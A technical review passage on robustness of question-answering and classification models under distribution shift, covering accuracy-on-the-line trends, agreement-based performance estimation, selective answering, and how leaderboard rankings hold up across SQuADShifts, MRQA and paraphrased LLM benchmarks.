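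The first term on the right is a fixed number, the signal. The second is normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*‖*θ*‖, where ‖*θ*‖ is the length of the weight vector. The classifier is right whenever the noise does not outweigh the signal, so

$$\text{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is a signal-to-noise ratio. The probit of the accuracy equals this ratio, so the probit is the natural scale in this model.

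The shift now rescales the centre by *α* and the noise by *γ*, and also pushes the centre by an amount *β* in a random direction Δ of length 1. The new centre is *αμ* + *β*Δ and the new standard deviation is *γσ*. Putting these into the formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}') = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

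The last factor is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the random direction. With many features, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and the cosine is typically about 1/√*d*. The training data carry no information about Δ, so training does not align the weights with it and the last term nearly vanishes. This leaves a proportional relationship with the same slope *α*/*γ* for every classifier.

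Suppose the shift weakens the signal to 0.7 of its strength and leaves the noise unchanged. A classifier with 84.1% accuracy has a probit of 1, which falls to 0.7, or 75.8% accuracy. One with 97.7% accuracy has a probit of 2, which falls to 1.4, or 91.9% accuracy. The better classifier loses fewer percentage points, even though both lose the same share of their signal.

The derivation also shows when the line would fail. If someone chose Δ with knowledge of the classifiers, as in adversarial tests, the last term could be large and different for each classifier. If pretraining data contained information about Δ, pretrained models could lie above the line. The line also fails if the noise changes in shape rather than size. Miller and colleagues checked this prediction on CIFAR-10. Noise that was equally strong in all directions gave the R² of 0.44 in the table, while noise with the same correlations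 as the photographs gave 0.93.

### How well the model fits question answering

In the Gaussian model the line passes through the origin, because a classifier that guesses has a probit of 0 on both tests. The line for Amazon reviews, worked out earlier from two SQuAD models, has a slope of about 1 and an intercept of about −0.60. If it passed through the origin, the ratio of the Amazon probit to the SQuAD probit would be the same for both models, but it is 0.60 for BERT-Large and 0.21 for AllenNLP BiDAF. A line through the origin and BERT-Large's point would give AllenNLP BiDAF 67 F1 on Amazon, 11 points more than it got.

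This failure also occurs with images. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports intercepts for several image shifts, including −0.22 for a rebuilt CIFAR-10 and −0.31 for ImageNetV2. The origin represents 50% accuracy, which is chance level only when there are two equally common classes. With ten classes, a guess is right 10% of the time, and a random span from a passage is almost never the answer, so there is no reason for 50% on SQuAD to correspond to 50% on Amazon.

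The Gaussian formula can produce an intercept if its last term is the same for all models instead of close to zero. That would happen if training on SQuAD made all the models rely equally on something less useful in reviews. This could plausibly explain a line with slope 1 and a constant loss, but the line alone is not evidence for it.

The Gaussian model is also hard to apply to F1, because it treats each answer as right or wrong, while F1 gives partial credit. An F1 of 80 may mean that four fifths of the answers are perfect or that every answer is mostly right. EM does score each answer as right or wrong, yet EM scores on Amazon fit a straight line slightly worse than F1 scores do. The Gaussian model is best taken as proof that a line can arise from simple causes, but it doesn't identify the causes in question answering.

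### Models that fail on the same questions

Another explanation, which needs no assumption about how features are distributed, starts from the fact that models tend to succeed and fail on the same examples. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent.

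Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, showed how this leads to a line. In the extreme case, a better model correctly answers every question that a weaker one does. If three models correctly answer 60%, 70% and 80% of the questions on a familiar test, then all three answer the same 60%, the two better models both answer a further 10%, and only the best answers another 10%.

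A new source changes how common each layer is. If the layers shrink to 50%, 8% and 9%, the models score 50, 58 and 67. A straight line between the weakest and the strongest passes through 58.5 at the middle model's position, half a point from its actual score. The line bends noticeably only if the second and third layers shrink or grow by very different factors. For models with familiar accuracies *μ*₁ < *μ*₂ < *μ*₃, the middle one's distance *r* from the line satisfies

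$$r \le \frac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2}\cdot\frac{2(\mu_3-\mu_2)(\mu_2-\mu_1)}{\mu_3-\mu_1}$$

if each layer shrinks by at most a share *δ*₁ or grows by at most *δ*₂. (The full result adds a small allowance for rare events.) With both at 0.2 and the accuracies above, the middle model is at most 2 points from the line.

Both conditions are necessary. Without a limit on the shift, the same three models could score 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle one 20 points off the line. Without similar errors, even a limited shift can change the models' ranking. Mania and Sra construct three models with independent errors and accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and apply a shift no larger than the one they measured between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The accuracies become 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which reverses the order of the first two models.

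Real image classifiers come close to the extreme case. For every pair of the 66 classifiers, the weaker one was right and the better one wrong on less than 9% of the images. For about three quarters of the pairs, this happened on less than 5%. This reasoning also does not single out the probit scale. Two straight segments joined at a bend fitted the ImageNet classifiers almost as well as a probit line, with an R² of 0.997 against 0.998.

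Mania and Sra tested their conditions only on images, but the argument applies to any test with right and wrong answers, and it can explain XLNet's odd result in the SQuADShifts study. XLNet led on SQuAD, so it must have missed few questions there that much weaker models got right. On the New York Times test, where its EM collapsed, it must have missed many such questions. The closeness condition rules out this kind of change, in which misses that were rare on SQuAD become common on the new test.

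The similarity of errors may also help explain why years of reuse did so little damage to the SQuAD test set. When models resemble each other, trying many of them gives fewer independent chances of a lucky score. For ImageNet, Mania and colleagues calculated that taking similarity into account allows at least four times as many models to be tested before misleading scores become likely. That calculation assumes the models are chosen in advance, but leaderboard teams react to earlier results. It is still not known why the models are so similar, though the cause could be shared training data or shared design.

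### Higher familiar scores with lower scores elsewhere

Both explanations depend on the shift being limited in some way, and on which models are compared. A model can raise its score on the familiar test by learning a shortcut, a pattern that works on that test but leads to wrong answers elsewhere. In question answering, one shortcut is to pick the phrase surrounded by the most words from the question.

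As an invented example, suppose that proper reading gives the right answer 80% of the time on both sources, while the shortcut is right 90% of the time on the familiar source and 50% on the new one. If a model uses the shortcut on a share *s* of the questions, its scores are

$$\text{ID} = 80 + 10s, \qquad \text{OOD} = 80 - 30s$$

The same two tests can produce a rising or a falling line, depending on how the models differ. The line falls if they differ in how often they use the shortcut. A model that uses it on a fifth of the questions scores 82 on the familiar test and 74 on the new one, while a model that uses it on four fifths scores 88 and 56, so each point gained on the familiar test comes with a loss of three on the new one. The line rises if the models all use the shortcut half the time and differ in how well they read. A model whose reading is right 60% of the time then scores 75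 and 55, and one whose reading is right 80% of the time scores 85 and 65.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue that earlier surveys missed falling lines for this reason. Using the tumour images of Camelyon17, they retrained only the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks, with ten random seeds and between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the classifiers from different stages of training formed a falling line. When they plotted only the classifiers trained for ten passes, with all the networks together, the points formed a vertical band instead, as an earlier large study had reported.

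They made the trade-off clearer by training 24 classifiers at a time with a penalty for relying on the same features. Some of these did better on the new hospital and worse on the familiar ones than any ordinary classifier, so choosing a model by its score on the familiar hospitals would have excluded them. The plots also rise in places, so improvement on the familiar hospitals helped on the new one up to a point and then began to hurt. Four of five further datasets also showed falling patterns to some extent.

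Most of this evidence concerns images. In one of the other datasets, WildTime-arXiv, models sort research papers by subject, and there too the training stage that scored best on familiar data was usually not the best on the new data. Teney and colleagues also found, in another group's published results on three tests of natural language inference, that models with higher scores on familiar data tended to score lower on new data. Models often learn shortcuts for this task, and those shortcuts failed on the new tests. In the same group's question-answering results, the two scores rose together, which Teney and colleagues attribute to milder shifts.

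In question answering too, higher accuracy on one distribution can go with lower accuracy on another. Sengupta and colleagues found a reversed ranking on contracts and technical support, and there is a trade-off between accuracy on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions and on those from another source. In both cases, models had learned something specific to SQuAD that lowered their scores on the new test. Most such habits still work on SQuAD-style questions about newspaper articles, forum posts and reviews, so the clean lines on SQuADShifts may partly reflect the choice of tests.

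In a newer experiment on images, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on mixtures of ordinary examples and examples where a familiar shortcut gives the wrong answer. As the share of shortcut-breaking examples rose, both models improved on shortcuts they had not met in training and got worse on ordinary examples. On a benchmark made only of ordinary examples, this training would have looked harmful. Because the experiment compares two kinds of example rather than two natural sources, it shows that such a trade-off exists in recent models but not how often a change of source produces one.

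### Estimating the loss from agreement

When models' scores on two sources fall on a line, the line's slope and intercept are enough to predict any model's score on the new source from its score on the familiar one. Finding the slope and intercept normally requires reference answers for the new source, but Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate them without any. They measured how often two neural networks give the same answer, and plotted each pair's agreement on the new data against its agreement on the familiar data. When accuracies fell on a line, agreements did too, and the two lines were nearly the same. On a rebuilt CIFAR-10, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.84 and an intercept of −0.22, and the agreement line had a slope of 0.86 and an intercept of −0.21. When accuracies did not fall on a line, as on Camelyon17, agreements did not either.

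This is surprising, because two models can agree on a wrong answer. An idealised case, which is not in the paper, shows how the two lines could match. Suppose again that a better model gets everything right that a weaker one does, and that two models never give the same wrong answer. They then agree only on the questions that the weaker model gets right, so their agreement equals its accuracy on both sources, and the point for the pair lies on the accuracy line. Real models do share some wrong answers. Baek and colleagues stress that agreement and accuracy are not equal in practice and that they can't yet explain the match. The match also seems to be specific to neural networks. Older kinds of classifier followed the same accuracy line, but their agreements generally followed a different one.

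For question answering, agreement is the F1 of one model's answer with the other model's answer as the reference. The simpler version of the method, ALine-S, works as follows:

1. Score several models on SQuAD, where reference answers exist.
2. Run the same models on questions from the new source, and compute the agreement of every pair on both sources.
3. Convert the agreements to probits and fit a line from the SQuAD agreements to the new ones.
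4. Check the fit. If the agreements do not lie close to a line, the estimate is unreliable.
5. Put each model's SQuAD score through the line to get its predicted score on the new source.

Suppose one pair of models has an agreement of 85 on SQuAD and 66.9 on the new source, and another pair has 90 and 75.2. The probits are 1.04 and 0.44 for the first pair and 1.28 and 0.68 for the second, so the line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.60. A model with 92 F1 on SQuAD has a probit of 1.41. Subtracting 0.60 gives 0.81, which corresponds to a predicted score of 79 on the new source, without anyone having to write answers to the new questions.

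ALine-D, the more elaborate version, also uses how much each particular model agrees with the others on the new source. For models *i* and *j*, let *A* and *A′* be the probits of their scores on the familiar and new source, and *G* and *G′* the probits of their agreement. If scores and agreements share a line with slope *a*, then

$$\frac{A'_i + A'_j}{2} = G'_{ij} + a\left(\frac{A_i + A_j}{2} - G_{ij}\right)$$

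All the terms on the right side of the equation are known. Each pair of models gives one such equation, so three or more models give enough equations to solve for the unknown scores. A model that behaves strangely on the new source, as XLNet did on the New York Times, should disagree with the other models there and receive a lower estimate. ALine-S would not capture this because it uses only the model's SQuAD score.

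Using 99 models from the SQuADShifts study, Baek and colleagues predicted F1 on Amazon reviews with an average error of about 2.8 points. Those models came from many teams. If someone instead fine-tunes one pretrained model several times, the copies may make nearly the same mistakes, so their agreement would stay high on the new source while their accuracy fell.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examines this problem by fine-tuning GPT-2 and other language models on SQuAD many times. ALine-D predicted scores on Reddit most accurately when the copies started with different random values in the new output layer, which selects the answer. Its average error was then 3.5% of the true score, compared with 9.6% when only the order of the training examples varied and 13.9% when each copy was trained on a different tenth of the data. BERT's scores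 were harder to predict, with errors of 8.6% on Reddit and 14.7% on Amazon even with random starting values.

The best results came from combining models built on different pretrained networks, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true score, so an error of 3.61% is about 2.9 points for a model that scores 80.

| Test set | ALine-D | ALine-S | Average confidence | ATC | DOC-Feat |
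|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 6.33 | 6.58 | 25.96 | 5.18 | 7.50 |
| New York Times | 1.64 | 1.75 | 25.96 | 4.01 | 2.80 |
| Reddit | 3.61 | 3.48 | 30.94 | 19.06 | 9.18 |
| Amazon | 3.61 | 4.93 | 34.93 | 24.35 | 7.31 |

The three methods on the right use the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. Average confidence takes the mean of these probabilities as the predicted accuracy. ATC sets a threshold so that the number of SQuAD answers above it matches the number of correct ones, then predicts accuracy on the new source from the share of answers above that threshold. DOC-Feat subtracts the drop in average confidence from the SQuAD score. These methods predict exact match because they have no obvious equivalent for F1, so their results are not strictly comparable with ALine's. DOC-Feat is a much stronger baseline than average confidence.

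ALine-D's 6.33% error on new Wikipedia articles is strange, since this is the mildest of the four shifts. For the leaderboard models in the SQuADShifts study, simply assuming no loss there would have given smaller errors, 0.9% for AllenNLP BiDAF and 3.0% for XLNet, although ALine-D was tested on different models. On Reddit, the same assumption would have been wrong by 14% for BERT-Large, so the method is useful mainly on large shifts.

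The method also works only on some shifts. The comparison leaves out those where the agreements had an R² of 0.95 or less, and on one of these, CIFAR-10 with added noise, ALine-D's error was 66%. Checkpoints of OLMo-7B, a language model prompted without any fine-tuning, did not follow a clear line on question answering, so the results do not carry over to models used by prompting alone.

In question answering, a good linear fit between models' agreement rates on the two distributions may not be enough to predict their accuracy on the new one. Agreement depends on the passages and questions but not on which answers people accept. On contracts, for example, models trained on SQuAD could all pick the same short phrase where the reference answer is a whole clause. Their agreement would be high but their F1 low. The unlabelled data would not reveal this, but a small set of questions with reference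 answers from the new source would.

### Deciding which questions to answer

A user cannot tell from an estimate of the average loss which answers to trust. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied a system that can decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. They trained BERT on SQuAD and tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets (NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA or Natural Questions). They used this mixture to imitate users who only sometimes ask the kind of question the system was trained on.

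A model can be set to answer only when its probability for its best answer exceeds a threshold, but the same probability corresponded to different accuracy on different sources. When BERT gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the other datasets. Its probabilities were lower on unfamiliar questions, but not low enough to match its lower accuracy. A single threshold therefore lets through too many wrong answers on unfamiliar questions or blocks too many right ones on SQuAD.

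Kamath and colleagues trained a calibrator, a second and much smaller model, to predict whether BERT's answer was right. Its inputs were seven numbers: the passage length, the answer length and BERT's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions that BERT had not seen and 1,600 questions from one unfamiliar dataset, then tested it on a different unfamiliar dataset. The results are averages over all 20 pairs of training and test datasets. The table shows the share of questions each method could answer while keeping a given accuracy.

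| Method | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, with BERT also trained on the unfamiliar dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the unfamiliar dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect knowledge of BERT's errors | 74.9% | 66.6% |

On a test of 8,000 questions, the full calibrator answered about 630 more than a selector using BERT's own probability, at the same accuracy. Most of the gain came from having a calibrator at all. The unfamiliar examples added 2.4 points to the share of questions answered at 80% accuracy, and the calibrator still answered far fewer questions than a perfect selector would. Running BERT 30 times with random parts of the network switched off, and giving the calibrator the averaged probabilities, raised the share to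 60.0% but multiplied the computation required.

Passage length was one of the most useful features. Without it, the share of questions answered at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. Long passages contain more possible wrong answers, but length also indicates which dataset a question comes from, so the calibrator may work partly by recognising SQuAD. Consistent with this, it hardly improved on BERT's own probability when the test contained only SQuAD questions or only unfamiliar ones. Examples from a dataset with similar passages helped most, as with TriviaQA and SearchQA.

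Some of the apparent overconfidence came from the scoring. The researchers tested a calibrator trained on NewsQA examples on TriviaQA, and inspected 100 confident answers that exact match had marked wrong. Of these, 62% were valid alternatives or differed from the reference only in where they began or ended. When a few thousand answered questions from the target source were available, training BERT on them and relying on its own probability worked better than using them to train a calibrator.

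## Whether leaderboard order survives a change of source

A model can lose 15 points on a new source and still be the best choice if its rivals lose as much. Anyone choosing between models therefore needs to know whether their order will hold, which can mean three things. Scores on the two tests may correlate, most pairs of models may keep their order (which Kendall's tau measures), or the top model may stay first, which matters to anyone who picks the top entry on a leaderboard. When the SQuAD leaderboard models were tested on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, their scores correlated well with their SQuAD scores and about 94% of pairs kept their order, but the leader lost first place on both.

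### Rank changes on SQuADShifts

Miller and colleagues published F1 scores for each model they tested, including the five MRQA systems. The counts below follow from those scores and ranks but are not in the paper.

| Test set | Models | Pairs that changed order | Kendall's tau | Largest SQuAD lead overturned, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 104 | 145 of 5,356 | 0.95 | 2.3 |
| New York Times | 104 | 266 of 5,356 | 0.90 | 7.4 |
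| Reddit | 96 | 275 of 4,560 | 0.88 | 9.3 |
| Amazon | 112 | 398 of 6,216 | 0.87 | 10.1 |

Leaderboard order depends much less on the source than scores do. Models lost more than four times as many points on Amazon as on the New York Times, but the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) is only 0.03 lower on Amazon. XLNet accounts for 33 of the 266 changes in order on the New York Times.

XLNet also led on SQuAD. Delphi, the MRQA system trained on six datasets, was fourth, only 0.4 points behind XLNet. The next table shows the score someone would have got on each source by choosing XLNet.

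| Test set | XLNet's place | XLNet, F1 | Best model | Best model, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 1st | 92.3 | XLNet | 92.3 |
| New York Times | 34th | 84.4 | Delphi | 93.4 |
| Reddit | 21st | 79.0 | Delphi | 88.0 |
| Amazon | 7th | 81.7 | Delphi | 87.7 |

XLNet, the SQuAD leader, scored 9 points below the best model on the New York Times and on Reddit, and 6 points below it on Amazon. Delphi, an MRQA system, had more training data than the leaderboard entries, but XLNet still does not lead when the MRQA systems are left out. Among models trained for SQuAD alone, XLNet-123++ led on Amazon and the New York Times, and SpanBERT led on Reddit. On Amazon, XLNet fell from first to fifth in this group, while XLNet-123 stayed second.

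XLNet is an extreme case, but the top model is more likely to lose first place than a typical pair of models is to switch order. Suppose five models are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. Any two have an even chance of keeping their order on a second test, but the leader has only a one-in-five chance of coming first again.

### The range of scores and the top of the list

Tau is high on these test sets partly because the models differ so much. Their SQuAD scores run from 54.7 to 95.1, a range of 40 points, and about half of all pairs in the Amazon comparison are more than 6 points apart. Almost any test of reading would put most of those pairs in the same order. The ten models with the highest SQuAD scores lie within 2.4 points of one another, and their order is much less stable:

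| Test set | Tau, all models | Tau, top ten on SQuAD | Tau, top ten without XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| New York Times | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Reddit | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Amazon | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

The correlation between SQuAD and Amazon scores is also weaker among the top ten models, with an R² of 0.39 compared with 0.89 for all the SQuAD models. These ten are not unusually far from the trend line, but their SQuAD scores are so close that an ordinary distance from the line is enough to change their order.

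Two models *A* and *B* change places under a simple condition. If *A* leads by *g* points on SQuAD, the trend line has slope *b*, and *r* stands for effective robustness, then on the new source

$$\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B = b\,g + (r_A - r_B)$$

Model *B* overtakes *A* if its advantage in effective robustness is larger than the slope *b* times *A*'s lead *g*. On Amazon the slope is 1.36, so *B* needs an advantage of more than 1.36 points to overturn a 1-point lead and more than 13.6 points to overturn a 10-point lead. Effective robustness often differs by 1 or 2 points among these models, but very rarely by 13.

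### Swaps that are only sampling error

Some changes in rank may be due to sampling error rather than the new source. On new Wikipedia articles, XLNet-123 dropped from second place to fifth in the full list. The top five models on these articles all score 92.2 or 92.3, each with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.5, so another sample of questions could easily have put them in a different order.

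The interval for the difference between two models depends on how often they succeed on the same questions. If each score has an interval of ±0.6 and the two models' scores on individual questions have a correlation of *c*, the interval for the difference is

$$\pm\,0.6\,\sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

On the new test sets, the margin of error for one model's lead over another is ±0.85 points if their scores are unrelated and ±0.6 if the correlation is 0.5. SQuAD's own test set is about as large, so a lead there has a similar margin of error. XLNet's lead of 0.2 points over XLNet-123 on SQuAD was therefore too small to show which was better. On the New York Times test set, XLNet trailed XLNet-123 by 8.4 points, which is far too large a gap to be sampling error.

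Small differences in accuracy can also produce large changes in rank. Among the models trained for SQuAD alone, Jenga fell from 62nd to 71st on new Wikipedia articles, losing 2.7 points when the average model lost 1.5. That difference was enough to move it nine places because 28 models scored between 82.4 and 86.0 on SQuAD. On Amazon, Jenga lost 18.7 points but rose two places because models near it lost even more.

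MARS, submitted in September 2018, had the largest fall in rank on Amazon, from 27th to 54th place, with an F1 of 68.6. The fall was real, since an earlier version from June scored 0.3 points lower on SQuAD but 3.4 points higher on Amazon. The September version also lost 3.9 points on new Wikipedia articles, more than any other model. A new test set from Wikipedia would therefore have given some warning about MARS, but none about XLNet, which still ranked first on the new articles.

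### The order of the MRQA systems

The MRQA shared task provides a second check. Fisch and colleagues do not give a rank correlation between its training and held-out datasets, but one can calculate it from their scores for eleven systems, the ten submissions minus one without published scores plus two baselines of their own:

| System | Six training datasets | Place | Twelve held-out datasets | Place |
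|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Net | 84.1 | 1 | 72.5 | 1 |
| FT_XLNet | 82.9 | 2 | 70.5 | 3 |
| Delphi | 82.3 | 3 | 70.8 | 2 |
| HLTC | 81.0 | 4 | 69.0 | 4 |
| CLER | 80.2 | 5 | 66.1 | 6 |
| BERT-cased-whole-word | 79.4 | 6 | 66.3 | 5 |
| Adv. Train | 76.8 | 7 | 62.2 | 7 |
| BERT-Large baseline | 76.3 | 8 | 61.8 | 8 |
| BERT-Base baseline | 74.7 | 9 | 58.5 | 10 |
| BERT-Multi-Finetune | 74.2 | 10 | 60.3 | 9 |
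| HierAtt | 71.1 | 11 | 56.1 | 11 |

Eleven systems make 55 pairs, and three pairs change order, so

$$\tau = \frac{52 - 3}{55} \approx 0.89$$

Five of the 55 pairs of models were within 1 point of each other on the training datasets. Three of those five, each a pair of neighbours in the ranking, changed order. The other 50 pairs, with gaps of 1.2 points or more, kept their order.

Averaging over twelve datasets contributes to this stability because a system's unusual results on single datasets partly cancel out. D-Net had the highest F1 on ten of the twelve but was behind both Delphi and FT_XLNet on RACE and on QAST, which uses transcripts of lectures. The QAST result means little because that test has only 220 questions. By exact match (EM), D-Net led on only seven datasets, including just one of the six that the organisers had kept secret.

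A model's rank by average score can differ widely from its rank on a single dataset. BERT-cased-whole-word finished fifth on the held-out datasets overall but tenth of eleven on TextbookQA, which has questions from school science lessons. Adv. Train scored 2.6 points lower than BERT-cased-whole-word on the training datasets but 6.1 points higher on TextbookQA. The overall ranking carried over well from the training datasets to the held-out ones, but it would have misled someone choosing a system for school textbooks.

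### Methods that carry over when each is retrained

A leaderboard can also guide the choice of a method to train on one's own data. This use relies on the same methods coming out ahead after training on the new source. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) compared 20 modelling approaches, each a network design together with a training procedure, on 32 benchmarks. They trained every approach separately on each benchmark and tested it on that benchmark's own test questions.

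So none of these tests is out-of-distribution. A high tau means that an approach that works well when trained on SQuAD also tends to work well when trained on news articles, but a model trained only on SQuAD may still do poorly on news. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that SQuAD-trained models often do poorly on other benchmarks.

The approaches date from 2016 to 2020. Half of them, such as BiDAF and FusionNet, predate large-scale pretraining of whole networks, and the rest are versions of BERT and its relatives. For each combination, Liu and colleagues used the settings that suit SQuAD and five random alternatives, which made 3,840 training runs in total. They compared EM scores and, as a rough guide, treated a tau above 0.8 as high.

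| Benchmark | Difference from SQuAD | Tau with SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| QAMR | Very detailed questions about sentences, mostly Wikipedia | 0.94 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine two paragraphs | 0.92 |
| NewsQA | News articles, questions written without seeing them | 0.87 |
| Natural Questions | Google searches | 0.84 |
| DROP | Questions about quantities | 0.77 |

ALBERT xxlarge, a large relative of BERT, came first on SQuAD and on all of the other five datasets. These results are very stable compared with those of Talmor and Berant's transfer study, in which a SQuAD-trained model lost 46 points on NewsQA. Much of what made a method better on SQuAD evidently helped with reading in general, even though many teams had developed their methods on SQuAD.

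The wide range of ability contributes here too. All the pretrained approaches score above 81 on SQuAD, and all the older ones score 73 or less. Each group has ten approaches, so 100 of the 190 pairs compare a pretrained approach with an older one, and all 100 keep their SQuAD order on Natural Questions. Within the groups, tau calculated from the published scores is 0.91 for the pretrained approaches but only 0.42 for the older ones. RaSoR was last on SQuAD, 8 points behind FusionNet, but slightly ahead of it on Natural Questions. Liu and colleagues describe agreement as high within both groups, which is hard to reconcile with 0.42.

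BERT base causes 8 of the 22 changes of order on DROP. It leads the version of FusionNet without external features by 9.2 points on SQuAD but trails it by 5.3 on DROP. BERT base may have learned poorly something that DROP's questions about quantities require, or it may have trained badly with the settings used. The result for ALBERT base supports the second explanation, because ALBERT base scores about the same as BERT base on SQuAD but 8.6 points higher on DROP. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tune each approach fully for each benchmark.

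### How different a benchmark can be

The researchers then tried increasingly unusual benchmarks to find out when the rankings stop agreeing. Training on 20,000 of SQuAD's 88,000 examples gave almost the same ranking as training on all of them, with a tau of 0.94. With 1,000 examples, tau fell to 0.77.

Cloze tests, in which a model must identify a word that a program has removed from a text, also ranked the approaches much as SQuAD did. The rank correlation with SQuAD (tau) was between 0.85 and 0.88 on tests made from novels and children's books, 0.82 on a set of CNN news articles, and 0.79 on ReCoRD, another news test.

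The exceptions on the two news tests have different explanations. The CNN set replaces names with codes such as "@entity4". DocumentReader, a 2017 approach, normally treats every word missing from its fixed vocabulary as the same unknown word, which made the codes indistinguishable. Liu and colleagues corrected this, but both versions of DocumentReader still came last. They suspect the low ranking arose because other parts of its text processing were also too closely fitted to SQuAD.

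ReCoRD excludes every question that a strong older model answered correctly. Approaches weaker than that model ranked in an order only loosely related to their order on SQuAD, while stronger approaches kept their SQuAD order.

The SQuAD ranking no longer held on bAbI, a set of small tasks with computer-generated stories about people moving between rooms. On the simplest task, 18 of the 20 approaches scored 100%, so there was almost no order to compare. The other two were versions of SpanBERT, one of which was second on SQuAD. On a harder task, BiDAF++ scored 100% and RoBERTa large 39%, although RoBERTa large leads by more than 17 points on SQuAD. These tests had only about 100 questions and 900 training examples, but sampling error cannot explain a difference of 61 points.

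One benchmark uses passages of 150 randomly chosen words, and each question is a scrambled copy of the words around the answer, with some replaced by related words. The older approaches, half of those tested, ranked much as they do on SQuAD, probably because SQuAD also rewards matching words between question and passage. Pretraining brought no advantage. The pretrained SpanBERT large scored 0.4%, while the older FusionNet scored 64.7%. Since even nonsense text can produce a ranking similar to SQuAD's, similar rankings on two tests are poor evidence that both measure understanding. Both may only reward one skill in which the compared models happen to differ.

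### Language models on reworded questions

Users mostly prompt large language models without training them further, so it matters whether the models' rankings depend on how benchmark questions are worded. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks covering school science, general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. They used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each question and kept the answer options and their order unchanged.

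The researchers drew 1,000 random versions of each benchmark, choosing one of the six wordings for each question, and compared each model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the original. Most models did better on the original wording. On MMLU, a test of 57 school and university subjects, 28 of the 34 models did better on the original, 5 did about equally well and 1 did worse. But the order of the models hardly changed, and tau between the original ranking and the ranking by median accuracy on the reworded versions was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks.

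Individual answers were much less stable than the ranking. When given all six wordings of each question, models gave at least two different answers to an average of 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. The ranking can stay the same despite such changes if they affect most models to a similar extent, because gains and losses on single questions average out over thousands of questions.

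Some of the drop in accuracy may come from flawed paraphrases, since a question that loses a necessary detail is harder for every model. Lunardi and colleagues checked the paraphrases only indirectly, by looking at the pattern of the models' answers, and say that manual checks are still needed. Flawed questions would lower scores without necessarily changing the models' order, so they cast more doubt on the finding about accuracy than on the finding about ranks.

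The result has limited bearing on a change of source. Rewording by a program is a synthetic perturbation that leaves each question's subject and options unchanged. The models' average accuracy also ranges from 24%, about what guessing gives, to 87%, so most pairs of models were far apart to begin with. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study does not show how stable the order is among the much stronger current leaders.

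The same study's scores on the original questions show how much the order can change between benchmarks. Four large models scored within 1 point of one another on MMLU, where Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B led with 81% and Mistral-Large had 80%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text, Mistral-Large scored 89% and the Nemotron model 79%. A pair of smaller models changed order by even more:

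| Model | SciQ, science questions | RACE, reading exams | HellaSwag | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 57% | 43% | 61% |
| Aya-expanse-8B | 72% | 59% | 67% | 61% |

Llama leads the other model by 13 points on SciQ and trails it by 24 on HellaSwag, although their average scores are equal. Because the two benchmarks differ in task as well as source, the reversal shows the combined effect of changing both.

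EpiQAL, the epidemiology benchmark, comes closer to testing a change of source alone. On articles from a second journal, the order of language models changed little for questions about stated facts but more for questions that combine several findings.

### Fine-tuned and prompted models in one list

A leaderboard may rank models fine-tuned on the benchmark's training questions alongside models that were only prompted. Even if the order within each group stays exactly the same on a new source, the combined ranking can change greatly.

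In this invented example, three fine-tuned models lie exactly on the trend line *f*(*x*) = 1.2*x* − 30, and three prompted models lie 16 points above it.

| Model | Preparation | SQuAD | New source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fine-tuned on SQuAD | 92 | 80.4 |
| B | Fine-tuned on SQuAD | 90 | 78.0 |
| C | Fine-tuned on SQuAD | 88 | 75.6 |
| D | Prompted | 80 | 82.0 |
| E | Prompted | 78 | 79.6 |
| F | Prompted | 76 | 77.2 |

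The fine-tuned models stay in the order A, B, C, and the prompted models stay in the order D, E, F, so tau is 1 within each group. But D moves from fourth on SQuAD to first, overtaking all three fine-tuned models, while E overtakes B and C, and F overtakes C. Six of the 15 pairs change order, so tau for the whole list is (9 − 6)/15, or 0.2.

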